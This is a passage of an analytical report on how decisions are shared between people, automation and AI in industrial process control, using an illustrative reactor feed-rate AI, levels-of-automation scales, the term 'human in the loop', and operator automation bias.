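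Rammert credits the idea partly to the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins, whose work on "distributed cognition" studied thinking as a process spread over people and objects. In one of Hutchins's cases, a warship's crew had to bring the ship into San Diego harbour with damaged navigation equipment. Some took bearings while others plotted, calculated or corrected, and a workable division of labour emerged as they went along. Rammert concludes that such processes need no planning, specialised functions or hierarchy.

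A second case suggests that conclusion is too strong. Hutchins's *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* describes how MD-80 airliner crews prepare to land. As the plane slows, the crew must extend panels on the wings to keep enough lift, and the safe speed for each wing shape depends on the plane's weight. One pilot reads the weight from an instrument and turns a booklet to the card for that weight. The pilots then slide small pointers, called speed bugs, around the rims of their two airspeed dials to match the card. At 122,000 pounds, one pointer marks 227 knots, the minimum speed with no panels extended, and another marks the landing speed of 128 knots.

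After that, the pilots can watch the needle approach a pointer instead of recalling a number. Hutchins argues that the cockpit as a whole remembers the speeds, and that the pointers don't improve anyone's memory.

This distribution is highly organised. Regulations or airline policy require nearly all the practices that Hutchins describes, and the procedure assigns separate duties to the pilot who is flying and the one who is not. The crews still improvise a little. One orange pointer is about ten knots wide at its base, so pilots can use it to check whether they are within five knots of the target speed, although the designers never anticipated this use. A process plant in normal operation probably resembles this cockpit more than the damaged warship.

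An object that contributes a lot to a system's cognition may contribute little to its agency. The speed card is vital to the cockpit's memory, but it can only display what someone printed on it, so it would have almost no agency on Rammert's three-level model. Similarly, a control room operator may depend completely on an alarm list, even though the list makes no choices.

### The older socio-technical approach

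Socio-technical researchers stopped treating the single worker as the unit before Rammert did. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, traces their approach to a study of British coal mining that began in 1949. Mechanisation had broken the work into single tasks under coercive supervision, and absenteeism averaged 20%. In one new seam in South Yorkshire, however, miners worked in groups that swapped roles and shifts and largely supervised themselves. These groups had low absenteeism, few accidents and high productivity.

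Trist and his colleague Ken Bamforth, a former miner, concluded from this that a technology does not dictate one way of organising work. Their basic unit was the work system, a set of activities that forms a functioning whole. It included both people and equipment, and output and job satisfaction depended on how well the two matched.

The two accounts differ mainly in how they treat equipment. Trist describes people using equipment to carry out tasks, whereas Rammert holds that some equipment carries out tasks itself and could have done so differently, so the relationship between people and equipment keeps changing as the work goes on. Rammert directs his explicit criticism at a later formal theory by Günter Ropohl, which he thinks adds systems together when it should study how they interact. He also objects that Ropohl treats a machine taking over a person's function as substitution, while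 Rammert sees it as delegation.

On the substitution view, an AI that takes over the reactor's feed rate removes one duty from the operator's job. On the delegation view, it also adds one, because the operator now has to supervise something that makes choices. The delegation view seems more accurate, though whether operators can carry out the new duty is an empirical question.

### Hierarchy and framed interactivity

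The third step is to describe how the contributors fit together, and for this Rammert takes two modes of integration from the sociology of organisations. Hierarchy suits routine work with fixed inputs and a stable environment, as in mass production, while looser cooperation suits work whose inputs and methods keep changing, as in a research department. The technical version of this cooperation is "framed interactivity", in which technical parts can make some choices within an agreed frame.

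| Feature | Hierarchy | Framed interactivity |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the activity | Specialised functions | Activities distributed over separate units |
| Organisation | Mechanical and bureaucratic | Organic and open |
| Order of work | Linear sequence | Parallel processes |
| Coupling | Strong | Loose |
| Rules | Fixed and general | Flexible and specific to the situation |
| Technical behaviour | Programmed in advance | Adapts itself within the frame |

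In a hierarchy, such as the chain of command on a ship, each part does its job and passes the result along. Under framed interactivity, the parts work side by side and settle some things among themselves. The split between people, machines and programs may also vary with the situation. Rammert's examples from 2002 include robots that swap roles in a disaster and software agents that stop cooperating with agents that have proved unreliable. In 2008 he found that this mode was rarely used, but he expected it to spread.

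He also suggested in 2002 that it might be safer. Citing the sociologist Charles Perrow, he argued that layering rigid systems can increase the risk of unforeseen accidents. He added that people who know the limits of a system may pay closer attention to it. He offered this as a possibility and left the consequences for safety and responsibility to other work.

### One feed-rate change on the reactor

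In *Relations That Constitute Technology and Media That Make a Difference*, Rammert (1999) questions whether people simply use technology as an instrument. He asks, "Who is the subject in an atomic plant?" but does not analyze the plant to answer the question. The following list is this reference's own application of his method to the illustrative reactor. It assumes that the AI is running in closed-loop mode and has just raised the feed by 5%.

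| Contributor | Kind | Contribution to the change | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant manager | Person | Sets the production target | Weeks before |
| AI supplier | People and programs | Builds and updates the AI | Months before |
| Process engineer | Person | Sets the AI's objective and permitted range | Months before |
| Process safety engineer | Person | Specifies the shutdown at 95 °C | Before start-up |
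| Maintenance technician | Person | Calibrates the sensors | Weeks before |
| Operator | Person | Leaves the AI switched on and can override it | During the shift |
| Sensors | Machines | Measure flow and temperature | Continuously |
| AI | Program | Calculates the 5% and enters the setpoint | At the change |
| Feed controller | Program | Converts the setpoint into a valve position | Seconds later |
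| Feed valve | Machine | Lets more feed in | Seconds later |
| Cooling loop | Program and machine | Removes the extra heat | Minutes later |
| Shutdown system | Program and machine | Stays ready and does nothing below 95 °C | Throughout |

A remark by Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh about distributed cognition helps to limit the list of contributors to an action. They draw the boundary of a process according to how its elements function together, wherever those elements are. By that test, the list includes a supplier in another country who updates the AI, but not a printer in the control room. It also excludes the steelworks that supplied the valve, unless the valve fails.

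All three relations appear in this change. The engineer explains the AI's range to the shift (interaction), the AI passes a setpoint to the feed controller (intra-activity), and the operator watches the AI's screen and may override it (interactivity). A plant can lack the first even when the other two work perfectly. If nobody has told the night shift why the range has its limits, the operators will have trouble recognising a move that is permitted but unwise.

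Switching the AI to advisory mode would leave every contributor on the list. The operator, rather than the AI, would enter the setpoint, and nearly all the other rows would stay the same. The two modes differ in how the contributors are connected, which is a good reason for Rammert to include the connections in his unit.

The reactor's parts are integrated mostly as a hierarchy. Targets and setpoints pass downwards, each part has a fixed function, and the shutdown system overrides everything above it. The chemistry also couples the parts tightly, because extra feed produces extra heat within minutes whatever the software does. Framed interactivity exists only in the space the engineers have left to the AI. Alhazmi's reasoning model has more of this space, but still within fixed limits.

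Rammert expects this mixture in modern organisations, which mechanise their routine parts and handle the rest more flexibly. The arrangement on the reactor falls short of his ideal of "balanced and consented" frames, because the engineers set the frame and may never have asked the operators.

Whether advisory mode is more hierarchical than closed-loop mode depends on how the operator uses the final say. An operator who questions the AI's figure and gets a revised one is taking part in something like framed interactivity. But if the operator accepts every figure with a click, they have become a link in a linear sequence, and the system works much as it would in closed-loop mode.

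Rammert's suggestion about safety seems right for only part of this plant. Operators, engineers and programs may well be better at finding out why the temperature is rising if they can share the work flexibly, as the warship's crew did. But the shutdown limit protects the reactor because nobody can renegotiate it during an upset, and the low accident frequencies that safety engineers calculate depend on keeping it separate.

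### Whether a list of contributors settles who decided

A plant manager could object that after a bad feed change, they want to know who decided on it, and a table with a dozen rows, including one for a valve, doesn't settle that. The table might even help people evade the question, since anyone listed can blame the other eleven entries.

The best reply uses the rest of Rammert's unit, the levels of agency. These exclude most of the rows, because the sensors, the valve and the simple controllers had no alternatives to compare. The remaining contributors had real options, and they decided different things. The manager decided how much to produce, the supplier how the AI would search for improvements, and the engineer what limits it had to stay within. The AI decided the size and timing of this particular increase, and the operator let it run. The question "Who decided?" therefore covers several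 decisions, and an investigator who had stopped at the operator would have missed most of them.

This reply works, but it needs a procedure for working out which contributor settled a particular step, and Rammert gives none. Some cases on the reactor are unclear. An operator who leaves the AI running may have judged the increase safe or may not have noticed it, and the list is the same either way. Finding the locus of decision (the person, program or rule that in fact settles what is done at a given step) requires breaking the decision itself into parts.

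### Whether sharing out agency hides unequal power

The other objection is political, since a critic could say that the theory leaves out power. Rammert calls the airline a "powerful principal agent" when he compares it with its crew, but once the hybrid constellation becomes the unit of analysis, the airline is one contributor among many. On the reactor list, the AI supplier and the feed valve each have one row. The critic could also see evasion in Rammert's statements that users of advanced technology are neither its masters nor its slaves, and that one must judge questions of mastery or manipulation "case by case".

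Recent authors who build on Rammert make some points that the critic could use. Schrape notes that large infrastructure systems have created new inequalities of power as well as new possibilities. Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, point out that a few large companies control much of the data and digital infrastructure behind automated systems. In their example from child psychiatry, therapists trying out a wristband that detects stress have to rely on data processing that they barely understand and can hardly influence. Kropp and Renner add that when such networks are poorly coordinated, participants know too little about one another and accountability becomes fragmented.

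In Rammert's defence, his model distributes agency unequally, giving contributors different levels and degrees of it. His list also includes the airline, which people omit when they name only the pilot. A good list can therefore reveal power that the usual answer leaves out. In the reactor case, it shifts attention from the operator, who took no action, to the engineer who set the AI's range and the manager who set the target.

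I would accept this defence of the method only if we also ask whose limits each contributor can change, which Rammert doesn't require. The engineer can widen or narrow the AI's range. The operator can cancel a move but usually can't alter the range, and may have to explain the lost production afterwards. The supplier may be able to change how the AI behaves with an update that the operator never sees. These differences don't follow from the level of agency, since the AI may compare more options in a minute than the engineer does in a year and still be unable to change its own range.

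The older approach had an advantage here. Trist valued the miners' arrangement partly because it gave them more power over how they worked. They had proposed the staffing themselves, with their union's support. An analyst with the same concern would ask the reactor's operators whether they helped set the range within which the AI now adjusts their feed.

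## Which part of a decision is handed over

A plant can hand one part of a decision to an AI and keep the rest. Sociologists and engineers have each listed these parts, but neither list quite covers a feed change on the illustrative reactor.

The sociological list comes from Schulz-Schaeffer (2019), in *Die Autonomie instrumentell genutzter Technik* ("The Autonomy of Technology Used as an Instrument"). In his earlier work with Rammert, he graded what a contributor can do. Here he asks how people and devices divide up the abilities that an action requires. Autonomy in this sense is a property of the arrangement between them, so examining the device alone is not enough to establish it. He starts with the least autonomous technology he can think of and works upwards.

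### The coffee machine

Schulz-Schaeffer distinguishes three dimensions of action. The effective dimension is bringing about the change that the goal requires, the regulative dimension is steering the execution so that it follows a plan, and the intentional dimension is setting the goal from which the plan follows. A person making filter coffee by hand does all three. They boil the water, put ground coffee in the filter and pour the water on bit by bit so that the filter doesn't overflow, because they want a pot of coffee.

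A coffee machine takes over the boiling and pouring. Its owner switches it on when they would otherwise have started to pour, and the rest of the plan stays the same. The machine also takes over some of the control, because how fast it releases water determines whether the filter overflows. The goal, a pot of coffee, is still the owner's.

Schulz-Schaeffer concludes that people who hand work to a device always hand over some of the steering too, even in the most one-sided relationship between person and device that he can find. A basic control loop fits this pattern, since it steers a valve towards a target that people chose. The control loop example and the later applications of his ideas to the reactor are this report's own.

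He distinguishes three reasons for using a device: to save labour, to do something better than by hand, or to do something that was impossible before. A dishwasher mostly saves labour. The reasons can overlap, and the main reason for using a device can change over time. A company that buys an AI to adjust the feed presumably wants better results more than it wants to save its operators labour. This matters because a device that outperforms its user is harder to monitor.

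### Steering something and having it under control

Schulz-Schaeffer distinguishes "steering" from "having under control", which mean much the same in everyday speech. Steering means keeping the execution to the plan, while having something under control means being able to see whether the result matches the plan and to step in if it doesn't. The owner of the coffee machine no longer steers the process but still has it under control, since anyone who can pour water through a filter will notice at once when the machine does it badly.

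An ordinary banknote counter counts a thousand notes a minute, which no person can do. A bank can test the machine beforehand, but the clerk using it can't check the count as it happens and has to trust it. Checking a device that does something better than its user would take the same skill that the device was meant to make unnecessary.

A driver who uses a navigation device hands over part of the planning as well as some of the steering. Unlike a working banknote counter, which can only count, the device compares routes using reports of closed roads and traffic jams that the driver doesn't have. It may correctly choose a road that the driver would have avoided.

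Schulz-Schaeffer adds in a footnote that car navigation only plans, leaving the driver to follow the directions or ignore them, whereas an automatic parking system both plans and carries out the manoeuvre. This is very nearly the difference between advisory and closed-loop mode, though he isn't writing about process plants. The word "advisory" hides the fact that some of the planning has already passed to the AI when the operator reads "5% more feed" on the screen, whatever the operator does next.

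People accept this when they hire a lawyer or see a doctor. They hand over the planning because the expert knows better how to serve their goals. Schulz-Schaeffer explains expert skill as specialisation in typical situations, so a lawyer can help a new client by drawing on experience of similar cases. If that is right, the comparison gives a reason to trust the reactor's AI in normal running. It also gives a reason for caution in abnormal conditions, such as when the stirrer has lost its blades, because an AI developed for normal running has no special expertise in them.

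### How ready-made devices react back on goals

The coffee machine leaves the goal almost unchanged, but its maker designed it for many users, before any of them wanted this particular pot of coffee. Schulz-Schaeffer takes an example from the sociologist Hans Freyer, in which a thirsty walker drinks from a spring. Walkers who use their hands can shape them to fit, say, a narrow crack in the rock. A bowl saves them from having to shape their hands, but its own shape is fixed. Freyer says that part of the action now runs through the bowl as if on rails.

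Makers design devices for typical people with typical goals. Anyone with a slightly unusual goal has to adjust either the goal or the device, and which they do is an empirical question. Most people never notice this with a coffee machine, because they already want the kind of coffee it makes. They may notice it with a suitcase, when clothes they meant to take on holiday won't fit.

Devices that plan can affect goals much more, because choosing a means involves weighing goals and side effects against each other. The treatment most likely to cure a patient may also be the hardest to bear. A route planner may pick a faster train connection with a greater risk of missing the change. A traveller who cared most about being on time may then discover after setting off that the planner weighted speed above reliability.

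The same thing could happen on the reactor. Suppose the plant manager wants as much product as the plant can safely make. An operator would use some judgement in interpreting that, and might stop raising the feed when the cooling valve is 80% open. The AI needs the goal in numbers, and its objective might reward every extra tonne until the valve is 95% open. (Both figures are invented.) Nobody has changed the goal, but the plant now runs on a more exact and bolder version of it. The engineer who wrote the objective made that choice, or perhaps the supplier did by shipping a default setting meant for a typical plant rather than this one.

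It is harder to say where an intention comes from when technology makes new actions possible. Schulz-Schaeffer has his walker pass the spring again, this time carrying an empty bottle, which the walker fills in case of thirst later. The classical answer is that the intention came from the walker, since the purpose of the water is to quench a human thirst. But people have many possible goals at any moment, and the bottle turned this one into an actual goal. If the walker had come upon a bench instead, the goal might have been to sit down. Schulz-Schaeffer thinks there is truth in both answers and doesn't choose between them.

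Introducing an AI can change which goals a plant's managers set. Running all day just inside the cooling system's limit is a sensible target only if something can recalculate the feed every few minutes. A manager who asks for this is still setting the goal, but nobody would have set it before the AI arrived.

Schulz-Schaeffer's analysis is conceptual, with household examples and no measurements. It covers only devices that people use as means to an end, though he notes that companies sometimes adopt technology for political reasons or because others have done so. Within those limits, it explains why "the AI only executes, people set the goals" is too simple a description of almost any system that plans.

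### Ten levels and four functions

The standard scale for how much a computer does comes from engineering research on remote-controlled vehicles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) describes machines whose arms and sensors a person operates from a distance, with a computer doing some of the work, and divides the computer's role into ten levels. The table paraphrases the version of the scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000).

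| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options down to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
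| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

On the reactor, levels 2 to 4 are advisory mode and levels 6 to 10 are closed-loop mode. Level 5 is harder to classify because the operator makes the choice but the computer enters the setpoint. It seems closer to advisory mode, since nothing reaches the process until a person agrees, but it shows that choosing an action and carrying it out can be handed over separately.

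The 2000 paper divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying the decision out. Each function can have its own level of automation, so a system is described by four levels instead of one. The division was meant to help designers choose which functions to automate and how far. The abstract includes the warning that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

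Sensors acquire the information and the AI analyses it in both of the reactor's modes, and these two functions are automated to much the same high level in each. The modes differ only in the last two functions, choosing an action and carrying it out. Operators therefore depend on the sensors and the AI to know the state of the process about as heavily in advisory mode as in closed-loop mode.

The four functions do not include setting goals. The first is acquiring information, and by then somebody has already decided what the system is for and what is worth measuring. This omission was probably harmless for undersea vehicles, because the person at the controls usually knew what the vehicle was supposed to pick up. It matters in a plant, where one person sets the production target and another sits in the control room.

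### Objections to the scales

The ten-level scale also measures both how autonomous the computer is and how much it communicates. Lundberg and Johansson (2021) observe in *A framework for describing interaction between human operators* that, on it, the computer becomes less communicative as it becomes more autonomous, until only a silent black box is left. The two needn't go together. An AI could change the feed without asking and still report every change with its reasons, and another could wait for approval while revealing almost nothing.

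Jamieson and Skraaning, who have some twenty years of experience with simulator studies of complex process control, make the most sweeping criticism. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they argue that the whole idea of levels of automation may be beyond repair. A plant runs many automatic devices side by side, including protections, controllers, scripts and routines, and they found that assigning such a mixture to a level on one scale is largely guesswork.

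Practitioners have had similar problems with levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a report for the US aviation regulator about airlines that had written strict levels into their policies. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management system independently, and the resulting combinations can't be ranked from less to more automated. Several airlines dropped the levels and let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a software architect from the oilfield services company Schlumberger asked whether anyone had found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

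Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that the levels predict how well people perform. The main review supporting the levels covered 18 studies. Only four of these used participants other than students, and those four give the predictions little support. Jamieson and Skraaning suspect that the concepts themselves are flawed and that finer versions won't help. They warn that separate scales for each function could end up describing one unique situation after another.

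A related objection is to dividing up tasks at all. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) argue that automation transforms the work people still do. They criticize lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at" for assuming that a machine can take over a task and leave everything else unchanged. Designers, they argue, should instead ask how to make people and machines get along. The scales also mostly assume one person working with one machine. Palanque, in *A Groupware and Automation Design Perspective on HumanS-AutomationS Teaming*, makes this criticism of research on human-machine teams in general. A control room with several operators and dozens of automatic functions does not fit that assumption.

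These objections weaken the scales more as predictions than as descriptions. It is clear and useful to say that the feed AI acts after a two-minute chance to veto, and "level 6" is a convenient name for that arrangement. The label becomes a problem when people apply it to the whole plant.

### Two recent schemes for sharing out decisions

Newer schemes mostly give up the single ladder, but they still sort systems into a few broad types. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, write about power grids, railways and air traffic. They distinguish three modes, partly by using the functions from 2000:

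- In AI-assisted full human control, the AI gathers and combines information and may help to select a decision, but a person carries out every action.
- In joint decision-making, the person and the AI can each observe, decide and act independently. They have to keep each other informed of who is doing what.
- In full AI-based control, the AI runs simple functions by itself and the operator combines them to get a task done. If something fails, the operator must be able to step in at a much more detailed level.

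Their worked example is GridOptions, one of the first AI tools to support decisions in a grid control room. It checks for overloaded power lines up to 24 hours ahead and offers several plans for relieving them, each with a different balance between grid security and simplicity. Operators see the advantages and disadvantages of each plan, so they do more than accept or reject a single answer. The tool works only in the full human control mode, and Leyli-abadi and colleagues want it proven there before anyone tries the other two modes. They suggest that operators should next be able to enter their own plans for comparison.

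The modes overlap, despite their distinct names. Joint decision-making includes a version in which the AI gives specific advice that the operator can accept, reject or modify. The reactor's advisory mode works this way, and it could equally be called AI-assisted full human control. An operator who combines the AI's functions under "full AI-based control" is still making decisions. Leyli-abadi and colleagues seem aware of the limits of their types, since they say no "one-size-fits-all" distribution exists and designers have to reconsider the distribution for each field or situation.

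A scheme for manufacturing goes further into how to choose. Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?*, describe any action in a company as a loop. Something triggers it, someone or something makes a decision, and execution follows. A further step, which they call control, can check the decision, the execution or both. They speak of "user agency" when a person owns the loop, "system agency" when the AI does, and "mixed agency" when both work on it. (They use the word for who is in charge, which is narrower than a capacity to contribute.)

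An "orchestrator", which may be a person or an AI, assigns the stages. It considers what knowledge the company has in usable form, such as past data and written rules and procedures. It also considers whether the problem is routine, how serious a mistake would be, how clear the goal is and how many solutions are possible.

One of their two cases is the inspection of painted car parts. The AI checks each part for defects, and the part either moves on or gets sorted out. The company has thousands of past examples, the task is routine, there are only two possible answers, and a mistake does little harm, so the AI can handle every step. When a part is unfamiliar, the AI still decides and executes, but a person checks its work, and the corrections can improve the model.

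The other case is choosing a site for a new factory after a geopolitical upheaval. The goal is clear, but the situation is new, there are many possible sites and a mistake would be very expensive. The AI might screen locations, apply the company's criteria or challenge the managers' reasoning. Marx and colleagues think it unlikely that an AI would be given the whole decision. They argue that AI lacks logical reasoning, which is already out of date, and that dealing with the people involved takes a feeling for social norms, which has held up better.

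The reactor falls between these cases. Raising the feed is routine, with a measurable goal and a narrow range of answers, much like inspecting paint, but the consequences are closer to those of the factory. Marx and colleagues name a chemical plant as a tightly coupled system, in which the effects of one wrong decision can spread and end in catastrophe. They don't explain how to weigh one consideration against another, but they do say that high-stakes actions in such systems usually follow standard procedures and need extra checks. This suggests letting the AI choose within a narrow range and adding separate checks on both the choice and its execution.

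Both schemes are proposals. The inspection and factory cases illustrate the manufacturing scheme without testing it, and GridOptions existed before anyone described it in terms of the three modes. The schemes' most useful shared idea is that an allocation can change during operation. Marx and colleagues want an AI to reduce its own role and ask for help when it recognises a gap in its knowledge. That would be valuable on a reactor if the AI could recognise the gap, which is hard when the gap is a fault its sensors don't show.

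### Following a decision through time

If allocations change, a description of them has to include time. Lundberg and Johansson designed a notation for this that looks a little like sheet music. It marks the moments when a person or machine can perceive something about the process, make a decision or act on the process. Each mark goes on one of six lines, from physical objects at the bottom, through plans and priorities, to goals and the overall understanding of the situation at the top.

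They apply it to a landing in a simulated air traffic control tower. The controller finds the aircraft on the radar, checks the wind and scans the runway. These observations are at the lowest level because they concern physical things. The decisions are at higher levels, where the controller concludes that the aircraft is ready to land, the plan still holds and the runway is clear. With so little automation, the controller has to work out the larger picture from the details.

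Their other episode comes from a design for managing drones over a city. The operator sees a map of congestion and sets a congestion limit, and the automation then refuses some drones permission to take off. Observation, decision and action are all on the same line, well above the individual drones. But if the operator doubts the automation and starts to overrule it drone by drone, the work moves down to the lowest line. The difficulty is then reversed, because the operator has to find out which details produced the larger picture.

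The feed increase looks different in this notation from how it looks in a list of functions. The operator's real question is whether more product is worth a thinner cooling margin, which is a matter of priorities. If the screen shows only a feed rate and accepts only a feed rate, the operator has to translate in both directions. The notation also shows when an intervention is possible. Suppose the AI settles on 5% at 14:00 and the extra heat arrives at 14:10. In advisory mode the operator looks at the figure before any extra feed flows. In closed-loop mode the operator may first notice the change at 14:08, with two minutes left in which to cancel it cheaply. (The times are invented.)

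A machine can also briefly control the human. Lundberg and Johansson mention the "pull up" warning, which tells pilots they are about to hit the ground and leaves them no real alternative to obeying. An advisory system could have the same effect if it demanded an immediate feed cut during a temperature rise. In *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg describe a related design concept in which the person and the automation work in parallel at different levels, for instance one on goals and the other on plans. When the automation can no longer manage, it consults the person.

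Drawing long episodes in this notation by hand is laborious, and as of 2021 nobody had used it through a complete design process. It seems better suited to reconstructing a critical 15 minutes than to describing how a plant runs in general.

### One feed increase in six parts

This report divides the decision about the feed into six parts. The goal is the purpose of the change, and the limits are how far the feed rate may change. The options are the feed rates under consideration, and the choice is the selection of one of them. Execution puts that choice into effect, and an override cancels or replaces it afterwards.

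| Part | Advisory mode | Closed-loop mode |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Plant manager sets the production target, and process engineer turns it into the AI's objective | The same |
| Limits | Process engineer sets the permitted range, and process safety engineer specifies the shutdown at 95 °C | The same |
| Options | AI compares feed rates, and operator can think of others | AI compares feed rates |
| Choice | Operator accepts, changes or refuses the 5% | AI selects the 5% |
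| Execution | Operator enters the setpoint, and feed controller moves the valve | AI enters the setpoint, and feed controller moves the valve |
| Override | Nothing to override, since the AI makes no move | Operator can cancel the change or enter another setpoint |

The top two rows don't change when a company switches from advisory to closed-loop mode. The same people set the goal and the limits, and they may be off site when the feed increases. A range that is too wide is a mistake in both modes, but in advisory mode a sensible operator might refuse an unwise increase that the limits allow. An error in the limits therefore matters more once the AI makes the choice.

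The options row usually gets too little attention. An operator who is shown only one feed rate can refuse it but may not know what else was possible. A program that offers three feed rates, with the cooling margin for each, gives the operator a much more substantial choice, even though a table of who chooses would look the same in either case. How operators use such advice is a separate, empirical question.

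Operators can override the AI only when it can make changes on its own. The right to override is a different safeguard from the right to refuse, though people tend to treat them as the same. In advisory mode, the operator can refuse a change before it is made, so if the operator is distracted and does nothing, the feed stays where it was. In closed-loop mode, the AI makes the change first, and it stands unless the operator overrides it.

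In the table, "the same" means that the same person holds that part of the decision, but as Dekker and Woods warn, the job itself can still change. When operators made the choice, they could supply some judgement that the written objective lacked, such as stopping at an 80% open valve. Once the AI makes the choice, the process engineer has to put that judgement into numbers or do without it. The engineer's share of the decision has therefore grown, although the goal row shows no change. This is broadly what one would expect from Schulz-Schaeffer's analysis.

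The table shows who made each part of a decision. If the AI chose 5% within a range of 10%, the AI made the choice and the process engineer set the limit, so an investigator can examine each separately. The table can't be used to predict whether operators will notice a bad increase or whether the plant will run better. Jamieson and Skraaning would probably add, correctly, that a table for one reactor predicts nothing about the next.

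### What "human in the loop" leaves out

Companies and regulators often describe such arrangements with a single phrase, "human in the loop". At least four different versions of the reactor could claim it:

- The operator approves every feed change before it happens.
- The AI announces each change and goes ahead after two minutes unless the operator objects.
- The AI changes the feed and reports it, and the operator can reverse it.
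- The AI changes the feed, and an engineer reviews a month of changes and adjusts the permitted range.

A person makes part of the decision in all four arrangements. In the version with approval, the person makes the choice. In two others, the operator can veto the change or reverse it. In the monthly review, someone outside the control room sets the limits. Anyone who takes "human in the loop" to mean the first arrangement could badly misunderstand the fourth.

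More precise terms, such as "human on the loop" for supervision, only add another level to the scale. Each still describes the whole system with a single level, but the level can easily vary within a plant. Engineers might let the AI make changes of up to 2% by itself and require approval for anything larger. The same AI can then switch between closed-loop and advisory mode within minutes, depending on the size of the change. Meanwhile, the cooling loop runs without approval, and the shutdown system acts at 95 °C whether or not a person agrees. In Alhazmi's design, a separate program rather than a person checks the reasoning model's proposals.

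*Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation* (Zhang, Wang and Yi, 2025) reviews 134 papers on creative work with AI. It classifies how agency is shared by locus, dynamics and granularity, or roughly where agency lies, how it shifts and how finely it is divided. These categories are useful for industrial process control too, although it is very different from creative work. The term "human in the loop" covers only the locus, and indicates only that a person has some of the agency.

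An operator is also called "in the loop" if they are entitled to intervene, even if they lack the time, information or standing to do so. The term would cover an operator who has two minutes to object while three alarms are sounding, and whose manager dislikes lost production.

A night shift would need a longer description, such as "The AI makes feed changes of up to 2% and reports each one. The operator decides on larger changes and can cancel any change at any time without asking permission. The process engineer sets the range and the objective, and nobody on shift can change either."

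## When the system advises and the operator acts

The argument for advisory mode is that the decision stays with a person, because the AI cannot change a setpoint and the operator reads each recommendation before anything happens. Koelemij, who is wary of giving AI authority, accepts much of this argument, because even if an advisory AI is wrong, the human remains the final barrier between its recommendation and the consequence. Koelemij adds that advice can still influence action, for instance by changing how operators interpret an alarm.

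The argument holds only if the operator can judge the advice, has time to do so, can see the alternatives, and can refuse without being penalized. If any of these conditions is missing, the operator still has the right to decide, but the AI may in practice determine the outcome.

In the illustrative reactor, the AI recommends 5% more feed. The operator can't repeat the AI's calculation but can still check the recommendation by looking at how far the cooling valve is open, remembering what happened after the last increase, or asking a colleague whether the stirrer sounds right. Such checks are valuable when they draw on information the AI lacks. They are worth much less if the operator consults the same faulty sensor that misled the AI, because the same error will then lead them to agree.

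The time an operator has to consider advice varies within a single shift. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) concludes that oversight of AI reasoning is only as good as the person's capacity to perform it, and that the working environment produces this capacity. This seems to apply to process plants too. An operator who can think about the 5% for ten minutes on a quiet night will probably just accept or ignore it when there are thirty alarms on the screen.

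Whether operators see alternatives and feel free to refuse depends partly on how the advice reaches them.

### How a recommendation shapes a choice

A recommendation directs operators' attention before they accept or refuse it. If the operator was watching a slow rise in the jacket temperature when the message about the feed appeared, their attention shifts to the feed. Operators who are used to warnings may also take the absence of a message as a sign that nothing is wrong.

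The message also narrows the options by giving only one figure, 5%, which leaves out 2%, no change, and reducing the feed until someone has checked the stirrer.

The feed stays unchanged if the operator does nothing, but the recommendation gives the operator a starting figure. A doubtful operator may enter 3% as a compromise without asking whether the feed should go up at all. Psychologists call this anchoring, and *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) lists it among the biases that can damage decisions in a control room.

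Finally, operators usually have to explain more when they refuse the system's advice than when they accept it. If they accept and the change goes badly, they can say they followed the system. If they refuse, the lost production appears in the month's figures, but an accident they prevented doesn't appear anywhere. This can discourage refusals even if no manager threatens anyone.

Marot and colleagues, who work for the French grid operator RTE, use a common psychological model in which fast intuition continually suggests actions and slow reasoning approves or rejects them. They wanted AI to strengthen the operator's intuition while the operator's reasoning stayed in charge. But by their own description, slow reasoning mostly accepts what intuition suggests. If operators treat an AI's suggestions the same way, they will have little real control in routine work. Marot and colleagues warned that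 persuasive recommendations could lead staff to rely on the system too heavily and gradually lose their expertise.

Automation bias is the habit of giving automated advice too much weight. It includes following wrong advice and overlooking a problem because the system didn't flag it. People also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice.

### An experiment in a simulated formaldehyde plant

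Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, tested AI advice on 48 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering. The volunteers ran a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air and has 80 different alarms. A group of 23 worked with an alarm list, a production graph and on-screen procedures. The other 25 had all of this plus a box of AI suggestions. Everyone faced the same three faults:

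- The controller that maintains the pressure in the methanol tank failed, so the participant had to set the nitrogen flow by hand.
- The main nitrogen supply failed. The participant had to switch to a backup that took two minutes to start, and turn down a pump in the meantime.
- A cooling control failed in a way that nobody could repair from the control room. The participant had to call a supervisor, who sent a field operator, and keep the reactor from overheating during a flood of alarms.

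The AI combined two programs. The first was an influence diagram, a network of probabilities built largely from the physical equations of the plant. It diagnosed the fault, predicted the next ten minutes in one-minute steps and compared possible actions by their expected utility, which Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, write as:

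EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) · P(h | ε)

Here a is an action, h a possible state of affairs, ε the evidence from the plant, P a probability and U a value. The values reflected costs, such as an estimated $1 million for a tank explosion. The program recommended the action with the highest total.

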